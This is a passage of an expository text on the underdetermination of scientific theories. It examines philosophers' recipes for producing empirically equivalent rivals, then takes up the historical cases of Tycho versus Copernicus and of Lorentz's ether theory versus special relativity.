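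None of this is a reason to doubt T. The equation holds whether the probability of T′ is 0.9 or 0.001, and the recipe doesn't help us decide which. To estimate that probability, we would have to know how many good alternatives are likely to exist, and the history of a science is better evidence of that than logic. Some of the probability may also belong to theories close to T, such as the version with a slightly different mass. A realist who claims only that T is approximately true can accept those.

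Scientists can't do much with the bare denial in any case. Magnus (2003) makes this point in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science* by considering "none of the above" as an answer to whether light consists of waves or particles. The wave theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a small round object's shadow, and physicists found one, which favored waves over particles. But nobody could say how probable such a spot was if light was neither, because "neither" is too vague to predict anything.

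### Deceivers and unwatched candles

Another of Kukla's rivals is the hypothesis that the world obeys T when someone observes it and some other theory the rest of the time. Suppose we light a candle, leave the room, and return an hour later to find it shorter. According to this rival, the candle may not have burned while we were away, but it must be the right length when we open the door. The only way to find that length is to calculate how far the candle would have burned if T had been true all along.

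Kukla also suggests that powerful beings may be manipulating our experience so that T appears to be true. Norton groups this with the hypothesis that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils of animals that never lived. He argues that nothing in the fossil record favors 4004 BC over 8008 BC or last Tuesday as the date of a sudden creation, whereas the geologist's dates for the fossils come from detailed evidence. Anyone who takes sudden creation seriously must therefore divide its probability among an enormous number of dates.

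The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that all such recipes face a dilemma. He calls a recipe global if it works on any theory, and local if it starts from the details of a particular theory. *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (Stanford 2001) argues that global recipes merely exchange underdetermination for "familiar philosophical chestnuts". Descartes, for example, imagined a demon who deceives us about everything, including rocks and trees. If such a demon is a reason to doubt that protons exist, it is equally a reason to doubt that trees do, so it raises no special problem about science.

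That seems right about the deceivers, and about a world that changes when we look away, which would cast doubt on every unobserved tree. It is less convincing about the bare denial, which Stanford also counts as global. If T is the claim that there is an oak in the garden, then T and O(T) are the same claim, because oaks are observable. The bare denial then becomes the contradiction that there is an oak in the garden and there isn't. The recipe works only on theories that go beyond what is observable, unless "observable" covers only our own sensations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Earman made a related argument in 1993. He argued that a Bayesian has more reason to worry about hypotheses concerning unobservable things than about those concerning observable things that nobody has yet observed, and that this worry is not just general skepticism.

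### Parasitism

Laudan and Leplin objected instead that hypotheses like these are not proper theories. They are parasitic on T, because we can state them only by referring to it. To predict what the powerful beings will show us next, we have to work out what T implies, so positing the beings saves us no work. A full statement of the hypothesis would contain all of T and more.

Kukla (2001), in *Theoreticity, Underdetermination, and the Disregard for Bizarre Scientific Hypotheses*, answers that attempts to define a proper theory have failed. He thinks a Bayesian account better explains why scientists ignore the powerful beings. On this account, a hypothesis can fit all the evidence and still deserve no attention because its prior probability is tiny. This helps realists less than it seems to, because if a low prior is the only thing wrong with a rival, the evidence has not ruled it out. Kukla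 concludes that underdetermination survives in a Bayesian form. Votsis adds that Laudan and Leplin never say what a genuine rival is, so it is unclear which side has to prove its case.

Kukla is right that being parasitic does not make a statement false. Early in the nineteenth century, someone might have said that heat behaves as if it were a fluid when hot and cold water mix, but isn't one. This would have been parasitic on the fluid theory of heat and also true, but of little use until physicists worked out that heat is the motion of molecules. Parasitism is therefore better understood as a sign that a theory is missing than that the statement is wrong. In the case of the powerful beings, nobody has any idea what the missing theory would be.

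### Newton's laws with a velocity added

Van Fraassen's Newtonian example is a local recipe. In Newton's theory, each body *i* accelerates under the gravity of all the others:

*mᵢaᵢ* = Σⱼ *Gmᵢmⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)/|*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*|³.

If the whole universe had an extra constant velocity *u*, every position *xᵢ* would become *xᵢ* + *ut*. The force would not change, because it depends only on the differences *xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, from which *ut* cancels out. Accelerations would not change either, because *u* is constant. The equation would therefore still hold, and no measurement made inside the universe could reveal *u*. Newton believed that *u* was zero. Each other value gives a rival theory that conflicts with Newton's but predicts the same observations.

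Each of these rivals consists of Newton's laws and one further claim about the velocity of the universe, so they conflict with one another but not with the laws. Stanford objects that local recipes add claims that, according to the theory itself, we could never have evidence for. We can avoid the problem by saying nothing about the universe's velocity. This works well for Newton's theory, which later physicists and mathematicians reformulated so that acceleration is absolute and velocity is not. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that there is no general guarantee that we can remove the disputed part of a theory and keep the rest.

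Laudan and Leplin doubted that even these theories will always be empirically equivalent. New instruments change what we can observe, and auxiliary hypotheses change too. Someone might discover a law that connects absolute velocity with something measurable, so any judgment that two theories are empirically equivalent is provisional. Defenders of underdetermination have replied that it requires only that a theory have some equivalent rival at any given time, not always the same one. This is a fair point, but it assumes a steady supply of rivals, which the recipes were supposed to prove.

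### Two theories or one theory in different words

Some recipes fail because they produce the original theory again. Quine's example is to swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout science. In a similar example from Magnus, a physicist insists that "electrons" are the positively charged particles in the nucleus and "protons" the negatively charged ones around it, and swaps all their other properties too. If the physicist means by "electron" what we mean by "proton", we do not disagree about anything. If the words have their usual meanings, the physicist's theory is false. Either way, the swap does not produce a second theory that fits the evidence equally well.

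Quine generalized from such cases, proposing that two formulations with the same observable consequences express the same theory if we can turn one into a logical equivalent of the other by systematically replacing its terms. Magnus thinks this goes too far. It seems to imply, for example, that a theory in which space and time are curved is the same as one in which they are flat and a universal force bends the path of everything in them. Some philosophers have argued that the evidence supports one of these better than the other, which would make no sense if the two were the same theory.

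Norton suspects that all the familiar examples of empirically equivalent theories are flawed, and he sorts them, like pearls, into natural, cultured and artificial. *Natural* pairs arose in science itself, such as Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity, or two early versions of quantum mechanics. Philosophers made *cultured* pairs out of credible science. Hans Reichenbach, for instance, showed that measurements of a surface can fit almost any geometry if we suppose a universal force distorts all measuring rods. *Artificial* pairs set a real theory against something incredible, such as the sudden creation of the world in 4004 BC.

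He thinks the examples are suspect because of what it takes to prove that two theories have the same observable consequences. The proof needs a manageable description of those consequences, and normally the only one available uses the theory's own central terms. (If we could sum up everything observable without mentioning electrons, we wouldn't need electrons in the theory.) So a proof short enough for a journal article must match the structure of one theory with that of the other. If the two match completely, we can translate each into the other without loss. If one has extra structure, the other makes the same predictions without it, so the extra structure probably corresponds to nothing in the world. In both cases there is a good chance that we have two formulations of a single theory.

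Artificial pairs need a separate diagnosis, because sudden creation is clearly not a version of ordinary geology. The part of geology that the rival denies is needed to derive the rival's own predictions. To say which fossils the world contained when it began, one has to work out what millions of years of life would have left behind, and then deny that those years happened. Norton calls this "gratuitous impoverishment".

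He claims only that the provable examples are suspect, which is enough to block the inference from a handful of examples to all theories. His claim gives us no reason to believe that deeply different theories with the same consequences are rare. Even if there were many, it would be very hard to prove that they had the same consequences, so we would still have few proven examples.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, argue that outside trivial cases we can conclude that two apparent rivals are one theory only by removing something from our picture of the world, and that we need a good reason to remove it. Translating a chemistry book from French into German is a trivial case, because the translation still describes all the same molecules. They take a nontrivial case from Einstein. When a magnet moves past a wire loop, a current flows in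 the loop, and physicists in 1905 attributed it to an electric field around the magnet. When the loop moves past the magnet, exactly the same current flows, but they attributed it to a force in the loop, with no electric field. Most of them would have said that there was a fact about which of the two was really moving. Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation, and to do so he had to deny that absolute motion exists.

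Suppose someone adds to physics the claim that there is an undetectable dragon in the garage. When we ignore the dragon, we bet that nobody will ever build a dragon detector. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think there is no rule for making such bets, but they suggest two considerations. First, we should not treat a difference between theories as merely verbal if we have reason to expect that later observations will reveal it. Before anyone could detect neutrinos, physicists reasonably expected that better instruments would detect them, whereas no improvement to our microscopes would bring us closer to detecting absolute velocity. Second, we should not discard something that helps scientists develop a theory, as absolute velocity helped Newton. This is a good reason to keep using an idea, but it is weaker evidence that the thing exists.

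Laudan and Leplin recommended relying on scientists to judge which theories are serious, but scientists can be wrong about whether two theories are the same. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger argued that his wave mechanics was equivalent to Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, and physicists came to treat them as one theory. Magnus, following the philosopher F. A. Muller, holds that at the time they were not even empirically equivalent. Schrödinger pictured an electron as a vibrating charge spread out through space, so a detector in a small region should have registered only part of the charge. Treating the theories as one still turned out well, because within a decade John von Neumann had found a more general theory that included successors of both.

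### Why "grue" is a different problem

People often mention Goodman's "grue" alongside these recipes because it too can be applied to almost anything. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are only data-equivalent. The green hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after the chosen date will be green, and the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be blue, so looking at that emerald will decide between them.

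The tie is transient and concerns something we can see, so it is as much a problem for van Fraassen, who wants to believe what theories imply about observable things, as for a realist. Norton adds that "grue" causes special trouble for one kind of theory of evidence, on which seeing an A that is B supports "all As are B" whatever words we put for A and B. Quine's solution was to allow only words for natural kinds, which would not help us choose a value for the velocity of Newton's universe.

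Whether we can state a hypothesis without mentioning its rival may depend on the vocabulary we start with. "Grue" seems parasitic on "green" and "blue" because we use them to define it. But people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise) would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", and would think our word contrived. Goodman held that "grue" seems artificial to us only because other words are entrenched in our language.

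### What a genuine competitor would need

Allowing for that complication, we can reasonably ask three things of a competitor to T. We should be able to state it without mentioning T, it should explain some of the observations by itself, and its description of the world should differ from T's in more than wording.

| Rival to T | Statable without T? | Explains anything itself? | Conflicts with T in content? |
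|---|---|---|---|
| Craig's reduction | Yes, but only T generates the list | No | No, T implies it |
| Bare denial | No | No | Yes, without saying what is true instead |
| T holds only when observed | No | No | Yes |
| Powerful beings imitate T | No | It names a cause, but T supplies every detail | Yes |
| Newton's laws plus a velocity | Yes | Yes, but only through the laws it shares with T | Only about the velocity |
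| Exchanged terms | Yes | Yes, exactly as T does | No |
| "Grue" | Depends on the vocabulary | As much as "green" does | Yes, and observation can decide |

The rivals that clearly conflict with T about unobservable things all take their predictions from T. Those that don't depend on T for their predictions either agree with it or differ on a point that isn't essential to it. The bare denial of T is unusual among these rivals in that it may well be true, but it fails as a competitor because it doesn't specify which of the countless theories it covers is right.

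A theory of gravity from the 1920s is a better candidate for a real competitor than any of them. Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs showed how to replace Newton's gravitational force with a curvature of spacetime, so that a planet circles the Sun because it follows the straightest available path. The theory gives the same motions as Newton's, we can state it without mentioning a gravitational force, and it has its own explanation of why planets move as they do. Philosophers disagree about whether it differs from Newton's theory in content. Earman counts it as a serious rival. Norton thinks it is probably the same theory, because it lacks only Newton's distinction between bodies that move freely and bodies that gravity pulls off course, and no observation depends on that distinction.

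## A historical case: the planetary systems of Tycho and Copernicus

Around 1600, astronomers had two incompatible theories that put the Sun, the Moon and every planet at the same points in the sky. Neither was an artificial example constructed by a philosopher. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth spins daily and circles the Sun once a year. In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the most accurate observer before the telescope, published a rival system in which the Earth does not move. We know how the dispute ended, so we can see which evidence separated the two theories and how far astronomers had already made up their minds when that evidence arrived.

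### Tycho's system

In Tycho's system, the Earth rests at the center of a sphere of stars that turns once a day. The Moon and the Sun circle the Earth, while Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun. Tycho admired Copernicus's mathematics and, according to Blair (1990), praised him as a second Ptolemy in lectures in 1574. Ptolemy was the ancient astronomer whose Earth-centered theory most people still accepted. But Tycho thought that a moving Earth conflicted with Scripture and with physics. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, quotes his complaint that the Earth was a "hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion".

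Tycho also had an objection from observation. If you look at your thumb with one eye and then the other, it seems to shift against the background. This effect is called parallax, and if the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should show it too, shifting slightly over the year. Tycho could measure a star's position to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), and he found no shift. Copernicus had already suggested that the stars were too far away for anyone to see it. The distance from Saturn to the stars would then have to be 700 times Saturn's distance from the Sun, according to Kuhn's *The Copernican Revolution*. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic System*, puts the figure at 375, probably because he counts half of a star's yearly swing where Kuhn counts all of it. Either way, Tycho could see no purpose for so much empty space.

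Tycho's system also had a drawback. In it, Mars's circle around the Sun crosses the Sun's circle around the Earth, which would be impossible if solid crystal spheres carried the planets, as many astronomers had believed since antiquity. Tycho could accept the crossing because he had observed comets passing through the region where those spheres should have been.

### Why the planets look the same in both systems

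Take the Sun as the origin, and suppose that at some moment a planet is at **p** and the Earth at **e**. For Copernicus, the line of sight from the Earth to the planet is **p** − **e**. Tycho puts the Earth at **0**. The Sun is then at −**e**, and the planet, which keeps its place relative to the Sun, is at −**e** + **p**. The line of sight is therefore

(−**e** + **p**) − **0** = **p** − **e**,

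exactly as before.

Mars gives a numerical example. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Mars's is about 1.52, and we can treat both orbits as circles. The Earth passes directly between the Sun and Mars, and we call the direction in which we then see Mars 0°. Ten days later, the Earth has moved 9.9° around the Sun and Mars 5.2°.

| Ten days later | Copernicus | Tycho |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | (0, 0) | (−0.985, −0.171) |
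| Earth | (0.985, 0.171) | (0, 0) |
| Mars | (1.514, 0.139) | (0.529, −0.032) |
| Mars minus Earth | (0.529, −0.032) | (0.529, −0.032) |

In both systems we now see Mars at about −3.5°, so it has moved backward against the stars. In Copernicus's system, this happens because the Earth has overtaken Mars. In Tycho's system, the Sun has carried Mars's whole circle backward by 0.171 while Mars moved forward along it by only 0.139.

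The proof holds for orbits of any shape, and for distances as well as directions, but it covers only the Sun, the Moon and the planets. In Copernicus's system, the line of sight to a star at **s** is **s** − **e**, which changes slightly over the year as the Earth moves. In Tycho's system, the stars do not follow the Sun, so they should show no such change. Kuhn points out that this is the only mathematical difference between the motions in the two systems. The systems also differed physically, since a spinning Earth ought to affect falling bodies. The two theories were therefore never empirically equivalent, though they were data-equivalent until someone could detect these effects.

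### The phases of Venus

In Ptolemy's system, Venus moved on a small circle that always lay between the Earth and the Sun. Its sunlit half would therefore always face mostly away from us, and we would never see more than a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Venus must be beyond the Sun when it looks almost round.

The phases of Venus refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but did not help Copernicus against Tycho. The phase we see depends only on the relative positions of the Sun, Venus and the Earth, which are the same in both systems. A follower of Ptolemy could also easily adapt. Crupi (2023) explains in *The case of early Copernicanism* that one can turn Ptolemy's system into Tycho's by moving the Sun to the center of the small circles on which Mercury and Venus travel and leaving the other paths as they are.

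### The size of the stars

The best scientific argument against Copernicus concerned the stars. To the naked eye, a fairly bright star looks like a small disc, and Tycho estimated that a typical one was about one arcminute across. Let *W* be the width of the Earth's orbit and *d* the distance to the star. For small angles, the star's greatest yearly shift is *W*/*d*. If the star's true width is *D*, its disc has an angular width of *D*/*d*. Dividing one by the other gives

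*D*/*W* = (angular width of the disc) / (yearly shift).

In Copernicus's system, if an ordinary star's disc appears one arcminute wide and its yearly shift is less than one arcminute, the star must be wider than the Earth's orbit, or more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. In Tycho's system, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be of ordinary size.

Many Copernicans accepted the giant stars, according to *Not the Earth, but its orbit* (2019). Christoph Rothmann, who corresponded with Tycho, asked what was absurd about them, arguing that a greater king deserves a greater palace. Kepler calculated in 1604 that Sirius was larger than the orbit of Saturn, according to *The Challenging History of Other Earths* (2024). He argued that the stars were not other suns, because they were so dim for their enormous size.

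The telescope did not settle the matter at first. It made the stars' discs look smaller, but it also let astronomers detect smaller shifts. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured discs about a sixth as wide as Tycho's and assumed that he could detect a shift a sixth as large. As *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (2011) points out, the ratio of disc to shift was therefore unchanged, and so was the size that the Copernican system implied for the stars.

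The mistake was to assume that the discs showed the stars' true width. Light spreads slightly when it passes through a small opening, so a telescope turns even a single point of light into a small round disc. The disc of Venus in the same telescope was real, and nobody could tell the difference by looking. An early sign of the error came in 1637, when Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and saw the stars vanish instantly. The Moon takes about ten seconds to cover something five arcseconds wide, so a star with a real disc of that size should have faded gradually. Another sign came in 1659, when Christiaan Huygens reported that stars look smaller through smoked glass, which they would not if the discs were solid bodies. *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023) says that discoveries of this kind disposed of the argument.

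This was Duhem's problem in practice. Copernicus's theory implied giant stars only when combined with an auxiliary hypothesis about what eyes and telescopes show, and that hypothesis was false. Before Horrocks and Huygens, a Copernican who rejected the hypothesis would have been right but would have had little evidence against it.

### Riccioli's 126 arguments

In 1651 Riccioli published a treatise of more than 1,500 pages that included 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against. He rejected most of the arguments on both sides, some of them as silly. He thought that every argument for the Earth's motion had a good answer, but that a few of those against it did not. Later writers accused him of deciding the question by counting, but Graney, who has summarized all 126 arguments, shows that he did not.

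Besides the size of the stars, these included arguments about a spinning Earth. Galileo had argued that nobody in a closed cabin on a smoothly sailing ship can tell whether it is moving, and that the same is true of people on the Earth. Riccioli realized that rotation is different, because the ground moves faster near the equator than farther north, so a cannonball fired north should drift to the east. Similarly, the top of a tower moves faster than its base, so a ball dropped from it should land slightly east of the point directly below. Nobody had noticed either effect. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could put a shot into the mouth of an enemy's cannon, and concluded that they would have noticed their shots drifting if the Earth were spinning.

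Both effects exist, but they are tiny. A ball dropped thirty yards at London's latitude should land only about two millimeters to the east. A defender of Copernicus in 1651 therefore had to assume that the drift was too small for gunners to see, which was true but had not been shown. In 1679 Newton suggested the falling-ball experiment to Robert Hooke, who tried it without success. A clear demonstration of the Earth's rotation came only in 1851, when Léon Foucault used a long pendulum.

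Historians disagree about how much these arguments mattered to Riccioli. The Church had forbidden Catholics to teach that the Earth really moves, and Vanin thinks that Jesuits like Riccioli defended Earth-centered systems because they had to. He cites Riccioli's glowing praise of Copernicus as a sign of what he really believed. Graney, who takes Riccioli's scientific case seriously, points out that only two of the 77 arguments against the Earth's motion were religious and that Riccioli dismissed both. The two views can be reconciled, because the ban explains why a Jesuit could publish only one conclusion but doesn't weaken the arguments about stars and cannonballs.

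### Kepler's laws and Newton's forces

Kepler, who had worked with Tycho and used his data, announced in 1609 that the planets move in ellipses around the Sun. His predictions were far better than anyone else's, but the ellipses by themselves were not evidence against Tycho's system, because the vector proof works for any orbit. A defender of Tycho could have kept Kepler's ellipses for the other planets and had the Sun move around the Earth in an ellipse of the same shape as the one Kepler gave the Earth.

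Kepler's third law, published in 1619, was more awkward for Tycho's system. It states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Measured in years and in Earth–Sun distances, Mars has a period of 1.88 and a distance of 1.52, and 1.88² and 1.52³ are both about 3.5. The Earth fits as well, with a period of 1 and a distance of 1. In Tycho's system, those two figures describe the Sun's orbit around the Earth, so it is a coincidence that they fit a law about bodies that circle the Sun. The Sun and Moon, which both circle the Earth in his system, do not fit the law. Tycho thought that the Sun was about 20 times as far away as the Moon, so by the law it should take nearly seven years to circle the Earth.

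Vanin thinks this all but refuted Tycho, especially since Jupiter's moons obey the law too. That seems too strong for 1619, when nobody knew why the law held. A defender of Tycho could have said that the law applied to every center except the Earth. But the coincidence about the Sun's orbit would have remained, and it was real evidence for Copernicus, because his theory made the Earth a planet, so the law should apply to it too.

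In 1687 Newton explained the law by gravity, which made Tycho's position much harder to defend. In Newton's theory, two bodies that attract each other both orbit their common center of mass. The Sun is so much heavier than the Earth that this point lies deep inside the Sun, so the Earth does nearly all the moving.

One can keep the Earth at rest even in Newton's physics, but only by adding a force that gives every body in the universe an extra acceleration of −**a**ₑ, where **a**ₑ is the Earth's acceleration. A body with acceleration **a**ᵢ then accelerates at **a**ᵢ − **a**ₑ, which is its acceleration relative to the Earth. The extra acceleration is about 0.006 meters per second squared, and its direction rotates once a year. Popov (2013), in *Newton-Machian analysis of Neo-tychonian model of planetary motions*, calculated the paths of the Sun and Mars with this force and got the same orbits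 that one sees from a moving Earth. He follows Ernst Mach in attributing the force to the motion of the rest of the universe. *In Self-contradiction, Machian Geocentrism Entails Absolute Space* (2014) objects that his account conflicts with experiment and does not explain what holds the Earth still.

Popov's calculation is sound, because it describes the same motions from a different reference point. But he sets the strength of the force equal to the acceleration that Newton's theory gives the Earth, with the direction reversed, instead of deriving it from the distant stars. This makes his version of Tycho's system a parasitic rival.

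### Bradley and Bessel

Astronomers kept looking for parallax. Hooke announced in 1674 that he had found it in Gamma Draconis, a star that passes almost directly over London, but he had only four observations from an unreliable telescope. James Bradley and Samuel Molyneux tried again in 1725. They found that the star did move over the year, by about 20 arcseconds each way, but three months out of step with what parallax would produce (Timberlake 2012, *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars*).

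Bradley realized that the telescope moves with the Earth while light is traveling down the tube, so an observer has to tilt it slightly forward, much as someone running through vertical rain tilts an umbrella. For a star straight overhead, the angle *θ* is given by

tan *θ* = *v*/*c*,

where *v* is the Earth's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The tilt depends on the direction in which the Earth is moving, whereas parallax depends on where the Earth is. On a nearly circular orbit these directions are at right angles, which accounts for the three months. From an angle of 20.2 arcseconds, Bradley calculated that light travels 10,210 times as fast as the Earth and takes 8 minutes and 12 seconds to reach us from the Sun. The effect is called the aberration of starlight.

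As *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) mentions, Bradley himself saw that opponents could still deny that the Earth moves if they also denied that light takes time to travel. But they would then have needed another explanation for why stars all over the sky sway in time with the Sun. Saying that the stars circle along with the Sun would not have been enough, because nearer stars would then appear to move more than distant ones, while aberration is the same at every distance.

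Parallax does depend on distance, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured it. He compared the star 61 Cygni with two others close to it in the sky, so that aberration shifted all three equally and canceled out. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) gives his result as 0.314 arcseconds, which put the star about ten light-years away. The modern value is 0.287, according to *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017). The star's full yearly shift is twice Bessel's figure, or about a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected.

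To accommodate this result, a defender of Tycho would have had to make the stars follow the Sun. A star at −**e** + **s** gives the line of sight **s** − **e**, as in Copernicus's system. *Stellar parallax in the Neo-Tychonian planetary system* (2013) shows that Popov's extra force moves the nearby star Proxima Centauri in this way. The defender would then have copied every motion in Copernicus's theory and kept only the claim that the Earth is at rest.

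### Whether the early Copernicans had good reasons

The historian Owen Gingerich, whom Graney cites, remarks that scientists did not celebrate Bessel's result in 1838, because Newton had settled the matter long before. Vanin adds that by 1729, when Bradley published his discovery, nobody who was free to choose still followed Tycho. Astronomers had abandoned Tycho's system because only Copernicus's fitted a physics that also explained falling bodies and the moons of Jupiter. They had good evidence for that physics, although none of it came from measuring the stars.

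It is harder to say whether Kepler and Galileo were justified in siding with Copernicus in the 1590s. Crupi describes a widespread view that they were merely lucky. Duhem held that logic was on their opponents' side, and Kuhn wrote that Copernicus's appeals to harmony could attract only a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup" of astronomers. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought Tycho's theory was clearly the best available before Newton. The historian Noel Swerdlow, however, insisted that Copernicus had many very good reasons.

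Crupi agrees with Swerdlow and tries to identify the reasons. He argues that a known fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory's central claims together with another, independent fact, but not from those claims alone. For example, we sometimes see Mars at a right angle to the Sun. In Copernicus's system this is possible only if Mars's orbit lies outside the Earth's, and Mars must then appear to move backward whenever it is opposite the Sun, as it does. Ptolemy could get the same result only by choosing the sizes and speeds of his circles to fit. Crupi lists nine facts that he thinks support Copernicus in this way.

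This is a good argument against Ptolemy but a much weaker one against Tycho. Crupi treats Tycho's system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's, with the same central claims. If we instead take Tycho's central claim to be that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, most of Copernicus's advantage disappears, because the relative motions are identical. Tycho needs only the further assumption that the Sun's period of one year falls between those of Venus and Mars, where Copernicus puts the Earth's. Kepler reasonably objected to the gap that Tycho left between Venus's 225 days and Mars's 687. But in 1600 that was a small advantage for Copernicus, whose system implied stars wider than the Earth's orbit, and it was not unreasonable for an astronomer to prefer Tycho's.

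## A historical case: Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity

Tycho's and Copernicus's theories disagreed about the yearly shift of the stars, so better instruments could eventually show which was wrong. But the final version of Hendrik Lorentz's theory of light and motion makes the same predictions as Albert Einstein's special relativity about every measurement, so no instrument can decide between them. Both men were working on an open problem in physics, and Lorentz had most of his theory before Einstein published in 1905. This is probably the best historical evidence that serious theories, and not only artificial ones, can be impossible to ever tell apart by measurement.

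### The ether and the Michelson–Morley experiment

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light needed a medium to travel through, as sound needs air. They called this medium the ether and supposed that it filled all of space. If the Earth moves through the ether at 30 kilometers per second, the ether flows through every laboratory, and light measured there should travel faster with the flow than against it, like a boat on a river.

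Suppose that a crew rows at 5 meters per second through the water and the river flows at 3. Rowing 80 meters upstream and back takes 80/2 + 80/8 = 50 seconds. Rowing 80 meters straight across and back takes only 40 seconds. The crew has to point the boat slightly upstream, which leaves √(5² − 3²) = 4 meters per second for the crossing. For light with speed *c*, a path of length *D* and an ether current of speed *v*, the two round trips take

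along the current: *D*/(*c* − *v*) + *D*/(*c* + *v*) = (2*D*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²)

across the current: (2*D*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The light that goes along the current should therefore fall behind, by a distance of about *Dv*²/*c*².

The American physicists Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, reported in 1887 that they had looked for this lag. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles, and brought them together again. Where the waves arrived in step they saw a bright band, or fringe, and where the waves arrived out of step they saw a dark one. If one half lags by an extra wavelength, the whole pattern moves by one fringe. Mirrors sent the light back and forth until each path was about 11 meters long, and the apparatus stood on a stone slab floating in mercury, which made one slow turn in six minutes.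 A quarter turn exchanges the two paths and so doubles the effect. Since 11 meters is about 20 million wavelengths of yellow light, and *v*²/*c*² is about 10⁻⁸, the expected movement was

2 × (2 × 10⁷) × 10⁻⁸ = 0.4 fringe.

The actual movement was certainly less than a twentieth of the predicted movement, and probably less than a fortieth. The effect grows with the square of the speed, so the ether could be passing the laboratory at no more than about a quarter of Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometers per second.

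Physicists now faced Duhem's problem. The obvious conclusion, that the Earth drags the nearby ether along with it, conflicted with Augustin Fresnel's standard explanation of the aberration of starlight, which required the telescope to move through the ether while light traveled down the tube. George Stokes had tried to explain aberration with an ether at rest relative to the ground, but Lorentz had shown that Stokes's assumptions contradicted one another. Michelson and Morley concluded that they had refuted Fresnel's explanation, but they had no satisfactory replacement.

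### From contraction to the transformations of 1904

George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently blamed a different assumption, that the apparatus keeps its shape. If everything that moves through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), the lag disappears. In the river example this factor is 4/5, which shortens the upstream course to 64 meters. The round trip then takes 64/2 + 64/8 = 40 seconds, the same as the crossing. The Earth would be about six centimeters narrower in its direction of motion.

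Lorentz had a reason for proposing this, although it looks ad hoc and many people have called it that. In his theory, the electrical forces between charges change when the charges move through the ether. If the forces that hold solid bodies together change in the same way, bodies should shrink by just this amount.

In 1895 Lorentz showed that many other effects of the Earth's motion cancel out, at least approximately, if one describes a moving body with a "local time" that varies from place to place. He extended this result in 1899 and again in 1904, when he arrived at what are now the *Lorentz transformations*. In modern notation, with *x* and *t* for position and time in the ether, they are

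*x*′ = *γ*(*x* − *vt*) and *t*′ = *γ*(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism in empty space have exactly the same form in *x*′ and *t*′ as in *x* and *t*. For moving charges, Lorentz used the wrong formulas for velocity and charge density, which left an extra term in one equation. Henri Poincaré corrected this in 1905 and argued that every force, including gravity, must respect the same transformations. He had already seen the physical meaning of local time, *t*′, which is the time shown by clocks that observers set by exchanging light signals while ignoring their own motion through the ether. Lorentz thought of *t* as the true time and *t*′ as a mathematical aid, and he later gave this as the main reason he had not discovered relativity himself.

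Einstein derived the same transformations without an ether, using two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. For Einstein, *t*′ is the time for the moving observer and is as real as *t*.

### Which version ties with Einstein's

Norton says that only a "suitably adjusted" version of Lorentz's theory makes all the same observable predictions as Einstein's. In that version, the ether has a state of rest, Maxwell's equations hold in the ether's rest frame, and *all* the laws that govern matter keep their form under the Lorentz transformations. Moving bodies then contract, and moving clocks of every kind run slow by the same factor, √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Lorentz's theory of 1904, with Poincaré's corrections and extension to all forces, meets this description. The contraction hypothesis of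 1892 doesn't, because it doesn't include the slowing of moving clocks.

The river shows why clocks matter. Suppose that one crew crosses and returns on a course of 80 meters and another on a course of 160. In still water they take 32 and 64 seconds, so the second crew arrives 32 seconds after the first. In the current they take 40 and 80 seconds, and the gap is 40 seconds. With shortened courses along the river, the times would be the same as for the crossings. Contraction therefore makes the *direction* of a course irrelevant, but the gap between unequal courses still depends on the current. For light, as the lecture notes *Kennedy-Thorndike Experiment* derive, the gap between paths of lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂ is

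(2(*l*₂ − *l*₁)/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

As the Earth turns and circles the Sun, its speed through the ether should change, and the gap should change with it. Thorndike (1930), in a thesis on the experiment, described the theory that would predict this by combining a fixed ether, Lorentz's contraction and a single time for all observers.

Kennedy and Thorndike (1932), in *Experimental Establishment of the Relativity of Time*, looked for the change using light paths that differed in length by 318 millimeters. They built the apparatus almost entirely of fused quartz, put it in a vacuum, kept its temperature steady to about a thousandth of a degree, and photographed the fringes day and night. If clocks do not slow down, the pattern should move over six months by a thousandth of a fringe for every 3 kilometers per second of the Sun's speed through the ether. They found no such movement. The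 contraction-only theory could be true only if the Sun moved through the ether at less than roughly 15 kilometers per second, about half the Earth's orbital speed.

That loophole now looks small. Astronomers have since found that the solar system moves at about 370 kilometers per second relative to the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. An ether at rest relative to that radiation would have shifted the interference pattern by more than a tenth of a fringe.

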